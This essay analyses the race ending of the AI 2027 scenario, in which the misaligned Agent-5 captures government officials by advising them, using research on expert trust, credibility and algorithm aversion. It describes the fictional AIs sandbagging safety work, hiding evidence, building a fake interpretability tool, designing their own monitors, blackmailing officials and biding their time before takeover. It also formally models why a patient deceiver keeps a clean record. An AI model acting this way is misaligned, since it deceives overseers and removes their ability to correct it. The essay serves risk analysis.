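# How Agent-5 gains control of officials by advising them in AI 2027's race ending

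## What the race ending says happens between Agent-5 and the officials

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. It follows, mostly month by month, how AI companies might reach superintelligence (an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task) and how governments might respond. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who came from AI policy work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it engaging.

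AI 2027 aims for "predictive accuracy". Its writers do not recommend the events it describes and hope they do not happen. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This first produced what they now call the race ending, in which humanity loses control of AI. They later added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In an interview for AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that a detailed path is worth working out even if it is unlikely. The exact dates and vote counts below therefore deserve less weight than the mechanism that connects them.

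When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. In November, after the research group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Critics are unconvinced. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most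 important evidence behind METR's figure, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI than the scenario predicts.

The gradings can only cover years that have already passed, and everything that happens between Agent-5 and the officials comes later. AI 2027 claims much less confidence about that later period, and compares forecasting it to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

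### From the first advice to the 6–4 vote

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads American AI development. The authors invented it to avoid singling out a real company. Its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional.

Leaders in *AI 2027* rely on advisers well before any superintelligence exists. In February 2027 a staffer gives the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain, and he defers to his human advisers, technology executives who oppose nationalisation. In June, Agent-3, an AI system that OpenBrain built mainly for coding and research, begins to suggest how the company should allocate its resources and manage its relationship with the government. Executives doubt it at first, but their doubts fade as its advice on short-term decisions turns out well.

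Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy does AI research better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. AI 2027 attributes this to training, in which OpenBrain mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reliably reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. As a result, Agent-4 aims to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance.

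OpenBrain's safety team notices some of this. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at certain safety-research tasks, as though they had been putting effort into sabotage. Probes that monitor Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. But the probes also raise false alarms, and by then Agent-4 handles much of the company's daily operation, including its cybersecurity.

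In October, after a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government representatives. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Agent-5 does not exist yet, and humans argue both sides of the debate over Agent-4. The worried researchers ask the Committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

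### From November 2027 to 2030

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, after the vote, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and eliminating threats.

Agent-5 gains influence over OpenBrain before the government. In November 2027 the company deploys it internally, as 400,000 copies with a shared memory and access to the staff's emails and chat messages. From these messages it learns what sort of evidence would make the Oversight Committee halt development, and it keeps any such evidence from the Committee. It also learns what evidence would earn more trust, and produces that. AI 2027 gives an example in its notes, in which Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI system's thoughts. The tool gives accurate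 results in every test case but falsely reports that the thoughts of the system under examination are harmless.

Agent-5 also shows that, with more freedom, it could run power plants and datacentres more efficiently, develop profitable products, lobby the government for OpenBrain and help the armed forces beat China. The Committee is delighted, and OpenBrain grants Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas. The company keeps its monitoring system, although Agent-5 designed much of it. Around the same time, China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

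In December, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress gain direct access to Agent-5. They often talk to it over video, where it appears as a charismatic virtual person. It works like the best employee any of them has ever had, but a hundred times faster, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. Within a few months, it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials and knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the government.

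Agent-5 quietly slants its advice and brokers favours. For example, it tells one official what a certain senator wants and suggests that she might support the official's agenda in return. AI 2027 says that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup at this point, but holds back because humans could probably still switch it off and because it cares more about certainty than speed. It mostly follows the rules, though it may occasionally blackmail a stubborn official when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

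By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but those in authority, both at OpenBrain and in government, almost always accept its recommendations. It has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power, and monitoring no longer constrains it. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and politicians who take its advice manage mass job losses so smoothly that few people object. Agent-5 also convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The generals put aside their discomfort about removing humans from the loop and bring Agent-5 into the armed forces and the arms industry. Chinese AI systems make the same case to China's leaders.

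In 2029 the two countries agree, at the suggestion of their AI systems, to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which officially serves everyone but actually serves the two systems that designed it. Presidents and managers continue their jobs as a kind of charade, and AI 2027 describes political institutions as "too thoroughly captured" for resistance. By early 2030 government and media are completely captured, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build factories in areas where people live. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

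Agent-5 needs its influence as an adviser for only part of the story. In December 2027 the officials could probably still shut it down, so its position depends on their not wanting to. By the end of 2028, special economic zones under its management are producing a million robots a month, and in 2029 everyone knows that the AI systems could overpower humanity if they chose. From then on, it would matter much less if a president stopped trusting Agent-5's advice. For the story to work, advice must keep the officials compliant without a break for roughly a year, from the first grants of autonomy in November 2027 until Agent-5 has enough factories and weapons to manage without their compliance. That is easier than permanently controlling every official's mind, but still difficult, since the officials can shut Agent-5 down for much of that time.

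### Authority, capture, reliance and persuasion

In mid-2028, humans still give permission, but Agent-5 determines what they permit. The officials have formal authority, which is the legal right to decide, while Agent-5 has real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the same way, a restaurant owner has formal authority over the menu, but if she prints whatever her chef proposes, the chef has the real authority. She can take it back by crossing out a dish, but to do that sensibly she has to be able to tell a bad proposal from a good one. The officials of 2028 can no longer do that with Agent-5's proposals.

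Officials are captured when they keep their offices and legal powers but an adviser in practice determines their decisions. This would be true of a town council whose clerk drafts every motion and whose members pass them all unchanged. Nobody has broken a law, and an election may change nothing, because the new councillors inherit the same clerk. AI 2027 borrows the word from business regulation, comparing Agent-4's plans for OpenBrain to those of a corporation that tries to evade or "capture" its regulator.

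Reliance and persuasion are two ways an adviser can reach that position. Reliance means following advice without checking the reasons, because one believes the adviser knows better. A driver relies on a navigation app when he follows its directions without looking at a map. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through what one says to them. A car dealer might persuade a customer who wanted a small car to buy a large one.

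Reliance depends mostly on the adviser's record, while persuasion depends mostly on the adviser's words. The driver would take the same turn if the app had a dull voice, but he would stop listening after it had sent him down a few dead ends. The customer might have bought the small car if the dealer had been less gifted. In practice the two mix, since a dealer who has sold someone a good car before will find the next sale easier. They also mix in Agent-5, which has an excellent record and also argues and charms.

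The officials in the race ending go wrong because the adviser they rely on, Agent-5, has goals of its own and has falsified the evidence that might have warned them. Relying on an adviser is often sensible. Most patients do not check their doctor's reasoning, and most are better off for it.

### Charm or usefulness

On first reading, AI 2027 leaves it unclear whether Agent-5 needs superhuman persuasion to gain control of officials. The main text describes Agent-5 as a more engaging conversation partner than any human. Losing access to it would feel partly like losing a best friend, and even people who suspect it often mellow after long talks with it because it is so lovable and wise. These details suggest that Agent-5 must be more persuasive than any human adviser has ever been. But in an appendix on superpersuasion (persuasion stronger than that of the most skilled humans), the authors maintain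 that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill and charisma of a typical corporate lobbyist.

If Agent-5 needs superhuman charm to gain control of officials, experiments on how strongly AI systems change people's minds are directly relevant to how plausible this is, and limits on manipulative AI might prevent it. If ordinary reliance is enough, an AI adviser could gain the same control without saying anything manipulative, just by being right very often when advising people who are short of time.

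The capture also has several working parts, and some could fail while others hold:

1. Agent-5 earns authority through results. It gains autonomy step by step as it proves its value to the administration.
2. Experienced professionals act on a machine's advice, including in fields where they have judgement of their own.
3. Useful advice becomes advice that officials cannot do without. Those who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who use it.
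4. Agent-5 changes minds in conversation.
5. It gives leaders what they already want, above all a lead over China, and deceives them about its own goals.
6. One system advises everyone. The copies that handle classified material have hidden ways of passing crucial secrets to the rest.
7. Congress, the courts, the press and OpenBrain's own overseers fail to stop it.
8. Prosperity protects it. With growth soaring and new medicines arriving every week, people who predicted disaster become the butt of jokes.

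## How correct predictions and good results earn an adviser authority

In *AI 2027*, people gradually come to trust AI systems. The first users of AI assistants are reluctant to let them buy anything without asking. Over the next few years, the assistants become more reliable, and it becomes normal to let them make small purchases on their own. OpenBrain's executives come to trust Agent-3's advice in a similar way in June 2027.

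AI 2027 says it isn't especially hard for Agent-5 to gain more of the Oversight Committee's trust in November, partly because the Committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine and "nothing bad has happened since". People who still worry in 2028 hear much the same reply. By 2029 Consensus-1 has replaced Agent-5, and confidence grows with every week that passes without a dramatic betrayal.

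An official needs an adviser who is both competent and loyal, and a good record is much better evidence of competence than of loyalty. Agent-3's good recommendations show that it is good at its job, but a week without incident shows only that no AI system openly turned on anyone that week.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

Officials can't check most of Agent-5's reasoning, so they have to judge whether it is a reliable adviser. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can justifiably believe one expert over another when the two disagree, without first becoming an expert. The Committee faces this problem in October 2027, when worried researchers and confident executives give it opposing accounts of Agent-4. Officials face it again whenever a human specialist objects to one of Agent-5's proposals.

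Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

1. The arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other.
2. Whether other experts agree.
3. What people qualified to assess experts think of them, including their degrees and other credentials.
4. Signs of interests or biases that might distort what they say.
5. Their track records.

Laypeople have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they often can't tell whether the premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. They can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, since well-coached witnesses give them too. Agent-5 thinks much faster than any human opponent, so it would probably look better in a debate even when it was wrong.

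Judging an adviser by credentials or by whether others agree with him means relying on other experts. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if he would be just as likely to agree with the first expert when the first was wrong. A guru's devoted followers would agree with him either way, so having a thousand of them doesn't make him more believable.

An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An official can ask who pays a human expert, but no payment or employment contract would reveal Agent-5's real goal.

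Goldman thinks a track record may be a layperson's best evidence for judging an expert. A layperson who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to check it later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't know whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, laypeople can infer that she knows something they don't.

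People can judge repairs the same way. A driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. A good result is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers. A doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the scientists who landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find a series of steps that worked among countless others that wouldn't have.

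Trust can also extend from proven experts to the people they train. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to expect those trainees to be competent too. Agent-4 designed Agent-5, so by that reasoning the Committee has good grounds to expect Agent-5 to be competent, but Agent-4 also chose Agent-5's goals.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem. Goldman himself concedes that laypeople can only occasionally learn the track records of the experts in front of them. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate two expert witnesses.

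Unlike the juror, officials who spend hours a day with Agent-5 can often see the results of its advice within weeks, for example when it suggests a way to run a power plant or win a senator's vote. By Goldman's best test, Agent-5 does better than almost any human adviser could, even without charm, while its critics do badly because the disasters they predicted haven't happened.

But the test measures only expertise. Goldman defines an expert by how much she knows and how well she can use that knowledge to answer new questions. He lists interests and biases separately because this definition doesn't cover whether she is willing to share the right answer.

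### When an enemy also tells the truth

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) presents an economic model in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only by what he does. People become credible by consistently providing accurate, valuable information or by performing useful services. Even someone with bad motives therefore has a reason to be helpful for a while, since he may later gain by exploiting the trust he has earned. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how states manage secret sources of intelligence, summarise Sobel's work and later research by saying that early trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

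A stripped-down version of the reasoning fits in one line. Suppose a hostile adviser would gain *B* by betraying the official today, and expects to gain *V* in the future if the official keeps trusting it. Let *d* be its patience, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks future gains to what they are worth to the adviser now. It betrays the official when

*B* > *d* × *V*.

The hostile adviser tells the truth on small matters because *B* is small, and each true answer keeps *V* available. It turns against the official when a big enough matter comes up, and a more patient adviser waits for a bigger one.

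Agent-5 is extremely patient. AI 2027 explains in a note that colonising space a few years later would reduce what Agent-5 could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction, whereas a failed coup might let humans stop it for good. Suppose a coup would have an 80% chance of success in December 2027 and a 99% chance in 2030, and that waiting would lower Agent-5's potential gain by 1%. Its expected gain would be 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98% of the maximum, if it waited, and 80% if it acted at once. A disloyal minister who expected to lose office in 2029 couldn't wait until 2030.

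Experience with human advisers is a poor guide to whether Agent-5 is loyal. People grow old, need money and lose elections, so few disloyal advisers could behave perfectly for twenty years and still get what they want. A clean record of that length is therefore fairly good evidence that a human adviser is loyal, but much weaker evidence about Agent-5, which loses almost nothing by waiting.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how weak correct answers can be as evidence of an adviser's loyalty. An official might be 90% sure that his adviser is loyal, which means odds of 9 to 1, before the adviser answers 100 questions correctly. The official then multiplies his odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this record if the adviser is loyal divided by its probability if the adviser is disloyal. For simplicity, this example assumes that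 a loyal adviser would always answer correctly.

Suppose an official is 90% sure that an adviser is loyal. If a disloyal adviser would also answer correctly for now, a correct answer has a probability of 1 in either case. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the official should still be 90% sure after 100 correct answers, or after 10,000.

Now suppose that a disloyal adviser would try to cheat, and that the official would have a 5% chance of catching it on each question. Its chance of getting through all 100 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The likelihood ratio is about 169, the odds rise to roughly 1,520 to 1, and the official can be about 99.9% sure that the adviser is loyal. The result depends heavily on how easy cheating is to catch:

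| Chance of catching a disloyal adviser on each question | Confidence in its loyalty after 100 correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 99.9% |

The same record leaves almost no doubt that the adviser is competent. If the questions had yes-or-no answers, someone guessing at random would have about a one in 10³⁰ chance of getting all 100 right.

In practice, the official wouldn't know which kind of enemy the adviser might be. Suppose he splits his 10% doubt equally between an impatient enemy, which he would have a 5% chance of catching on each answer, and a patient one, which would give only correct answers for now. After 100 correct answers, his confidence in the adviser's loyalty rises to 94.7%, and further correct answers barely change it. He has almost ruled out the impatient enemy, so nearly all of his remaining doubt concerns the patient one, which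 is more dangerous.

OpenBrain has this problem well before Agent-5 exists. In April 2027, Agent-3's behaviour fits equally well with the theories that it has absorbed the company's rules, that it will behave differently when circumstances change, and that it is plotting and biding its time. Most people at OpenBrain assume the first because they have no specific evidence for the others. Agent-3 also fabricates data less often as its training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying.

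One way to learn more is to offer an adviser a fake opportunity for betrayal, known as a honeypot. For instance, OpenBrain's safety team tells Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave, then watches what it does. In the formula, a honeypot makes *B* look large while the real stakes are still small. But by this time the AI systems can guess that a tempting opportunity may be a trap, and a patient enemy would ignore any opportunity it wasn't sure of.

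The warning signs from Agent-4 in September gave the Committee some real evidence about its loyalty. If those signs were five times as likely to come from a disloyal system as from a loyal one, they should have cut a member's confidence that Agent-4 was loyal from 90% to about 64%. The quiet months after the vote can't restore that confidence if a disloyal system would have stayed quiet too, and they are even less reassuring because OpenBrain's quick fixes got rid of the warning signs. The Committee takes the quiet as a good sign without asking how much bad news a disloyal Agent-4 would have let through.

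### How well AI predicted events in 2026

Real AI systems have begun to build the kind of record that Goldman describes. A forecasting question works like his eclipse example, because nobody knows the answer when the forecaster commits to a probability, but anyone can look it up later.

In February 2026, humans were still better than AI systems at forecasting. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched a benchmark called FutureEval that compares AI systems with its community of users and with a selected group of Pro Forecasters. Metaculus projected that AI could overtake the community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

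In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on its ForecastBench benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two groups' results are statistically indistinguishable.

On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, while humans came third and fourth. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict datacentre construction.

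These results are impressive, but a tournament win is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it sounds. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Preseen's system came third in the spring cup but missed the top five in the summer. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That may reflect real skill, but newspapers report wins like this one and not the small losses of other bettors.

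AI's main advantage in forecasting, according to Telling the Future, is the amount of research it can do. In half an hour it can do research that would take a human forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Telling the Future argues that AI's judgement is still generally worse than a human's, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to, because humans often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

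Governments have started to buy these forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting startup, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. Officials who buy a forecast may still give it little weight. But AI forecasters already have the kind of public record that led OpenBrain's executives to stop doubting Agent-3.

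### From questions about next month to advice about the next decade

Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen within weeks or months. A president usually wants to know what will happen if he does one thing instead of another, and the consequences may take years to appear.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on conditional questions (those with an "if" in them) than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

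Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to act. A forecaster might rightly predict that more patients will die in hospitals that buy more ventilators, because those hospitals treat sicker people. A minister who concluded that ventilators kill patients would make a terrible decision. He needs to know what his choice would cause, and he can't infer that from a correlation alone.

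Goldman's solution of waiting to see who was right works for the eclipse but only partly here. After a president rejects a treaty, everyone can see what happened next, but not what would have happened if he had signed it.

Some forecasts are also hard to check because they concern the distant future. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it put the probability at 7% for the United States. Its answer included sensible reasons, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds. It also included the caveat that the United States doesn't routinely measure how many people have colds, so even in 2040 it may be hard to tell whether the rate has halved. A single outcome also can't show whether 7% was the right probability, since checking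 that would take many similar forecasts and many more years.

There is still a good case for taking short-term success seriously. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), also by Alexander, suggests looking for economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture when that view was unpopular. They were right about a confusing question outside their field, so they may also be worth listening to about investments. Alexander says he is only half joking. If general reasoning ability exists, an adviser who does well on questions that can be checked is more likely to be right about those that can't.

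Research on human forecasters offers some support. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. However, 300 days is less than a year, and the comparison implies that forecasts get worse as events get further away.

Developers may sometimes be able to test an AI forecaster without waiting for the events it predicts. They can give it only the information available at some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. In principle they could test ten-year forecasts this way, provided the system hadn't learned the answers in training. Many long-term plans also contain steps that people can check along the way. For example, if an adviser's factory designs keep working, it deserves some confidence about the next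 factory.

Perhaps the best argument for trusting an AI adviser's long-range forecasts is that no human foreign policy expert has a long record of correct ten-year forecasts about superintelligence either. Officials must listen to somebody, and it seems reasonable to prefer the adviser who has been right most often about everything they could check. I expect some of an AI adviser's skill to carry over to long-range forecasts, though less on questions where there is little data and much depends on judgement.

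That argument supports confidence in the adviser's competence, but not in its loyalty. Even a hostile adviser has a reason to give the right answer when officials can check it, but loses that reason when they can't. AI 2027 describes this difference as early as Agent-3, which passes honesty tests on well-defined technical tasks but tells users what they want to hear on more philosophical issues. Its flattery makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate.

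Agent-5 could advise well on those decisions, but it has a reason not to. The generals who accept its warnings about Chinese weapons in 2028 mostly can't check them, but they have seen Agent-5 succeed at many things they could check.

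## How far professional decision-makers follow advice from machines

By mid-2028 in the race ending, officials almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends. Its record gives them good reason to, but people often ignore advice they have good reason to take, and experts are among the most likely to do so. Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to advice from humans and machines, and some have run the same tests on people who work in national security.

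### Measuring how far people move

In the standard experiment, a person estimates something, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official thinks a Chinese datacentre will take 20 months to build. Her adviser says 10 months, and she changes her estimate to 17. She has moved 3 months out of a possible 10, so her weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the adviser and 1 if she had adopted his figure.

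People usually move their estimates only 30–35% of the way toward the advice they get, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). That is generally too little. Someone who gets advice from a randomly chosen person should normally average the two estimates, because the errors partly cancel out.

A better adviser deserves more weight. Suppose that the official and her adviser make independent errors and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If her errors have a typical size *s* and his have a typical size *a*, standard statistics gives the best weight as

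*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²).

If the adviser and the official are equally accurate, *w* is 0.5. If the adviser's errors are a third the size of the official's, *w* is 0.9, and if they are a tenth the size, it is 0.99. An official whose honest adviser is that much more accurate than she is *should* accept nearly everything it recommends.

The formula doesn't work if the adviser slants its estimates on purpose, as Agent-5 does. But an official who could check only Agent-5's honest answers would still calculate 0.99.

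### Dropping a machine after seeing it err

In 2015, people seemed likely to resist a machine's advice even when they could see that it was better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

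Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the right answer after each one. Others saw only the results of their own predictions, saw both sets of results, or saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction that was close enough.

The model predicted better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and nearly twice as large when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

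Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues think it arises partly because people forgive a human's mistakes more easily than a machine's. A driver who picks a slow route herself shrugs it off, but she might stop using a navigation app that picked the same route.

In one experiment, participants who hadn't seen any results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed about 6.

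The effect was often modest. In the largest experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Many people therefore still bet on the model after watching it make mistakes.

Dietvorst and colleagues also expected aversion to algorithms to fade when predictions are nearly perfect or when people don't see the errors. Their example is Nate Silver's election model, which drew plenty of scorn before the 2012 American presidential election. The critics stopped after it correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states.

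### Laypeople who prefer the machine and professionals who don't

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. In an experiment where all participants received the same advice, those told it came from an algorithm gave it more weight than those told it came from people.

| Task | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from people |
|---|---|---|
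| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' positions in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one person would find another attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average wrongly expected people to trust the algorithm less than they trusted other people.

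The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in the 2019 experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and even in the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't seen the model's results favoured it or were indifferent. It also matters whose judgement the machine would replace. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

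In the experiment most relevant to Agent-5, Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight and made three forecasts, such as the probability that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

The public again gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both, moving even less than the usual 30% of the way toward it. This made their forecasts less accurate than the public's after algorithmic advice, though the two groups were about equally accurate after human advice.

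This result fits poorly with AI 2027, since Agent-5 has to win over people like these professionals. However, the evidence comes from only 70 people and three forecasts, and one piece of advice was bad. It gave a 12% chance of Western sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The professionals also had no track record by which to judge the algorithm, so ignoring it wasn't obviously foolish, though they ignored human forecasters too.

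Overconfidence could explain some of this. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Someone who underestimates her own errors will put too small an *s* into the formula and give her adviser too little weight. If her adviser is three times as accurate as she is, but she thinks they are equally accurate, she will use a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

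That kind of scepticism is easily weakened because it rests on a mistaken view of oneself. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements. An adviser that kept track of who had been right would give them much more training, and could do so honestly.

### How officials treat machine advice

Officials can also show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Militaries worry about it because a wrong identification can kill people.

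*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did in 23% of cases.

That figure includes cases where the advice agreed with participants, who then had little reason to switch. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether each recommendation would be right or wrong. If they split these evenly, the advice would have contradicted about half of all first answers, and participants would have switched in nearly half of those disagreements, even though the advice would have been no more accurate than a coin toss.

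Participants switched more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well in practice rounds. They followed a human more often than an AI system when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but followed the AI system more often when told the adviser was still in training.

People with middling knowledge of AI switched most often, in 25% of cases, compared with about 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

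This fits AI 2027 fairly well. OpenBrain's safety researchers, who know the most about Agent-4, want to stop using it, while Cabinet members with a few months' experience of AI assistants are probably near the middle of the curve. But the experiment tested members of the public on a task for junior military staff, whereas a minister has hours or weeks to think about a treaty and can consult other people.

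The best evidence on civil servants comes from the Netherlands, where Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments for *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first two, with about 1,500 participants, they found no automation bias, meaning that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In the second, they also found what they call selective adherence, in which participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert.

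The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, a public failure can make a whole civil service more careful, which gives Agent-5 a strong reason to avoid even small scandals.

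What officials say about machine advice may not predict how they use it. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict if and how it is used* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people forecasting world events said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice. A senator who says she would never let a computer tell her how to vote may still be swayed by its advice as much as her colleagues are.

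### When governments ignore good evidence

Officials can also fail to consider advice at all. American intelligence agencies have long had access to crowdsourced forecasts, which combine many people's predictions and often beat traditional analysis. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why the agencies hadn't used these forecasts systematically. They found three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and many people's unfamiliarity with what the forecasting platforms could do.

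Experiments in local government found similar results. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs after learning about them. When the researchers told mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, the share of municipalities sending them rose by 10 percentage points. That is a large effect for a short briefing, but it did not lead most of the mayors who were told about the letters to start sending them.

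DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their communications. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), they report that the cities adopted the changes after only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes a city adopted. Cities were much more likely to keep a change tested in a letter they already sent than one that required a new letter.

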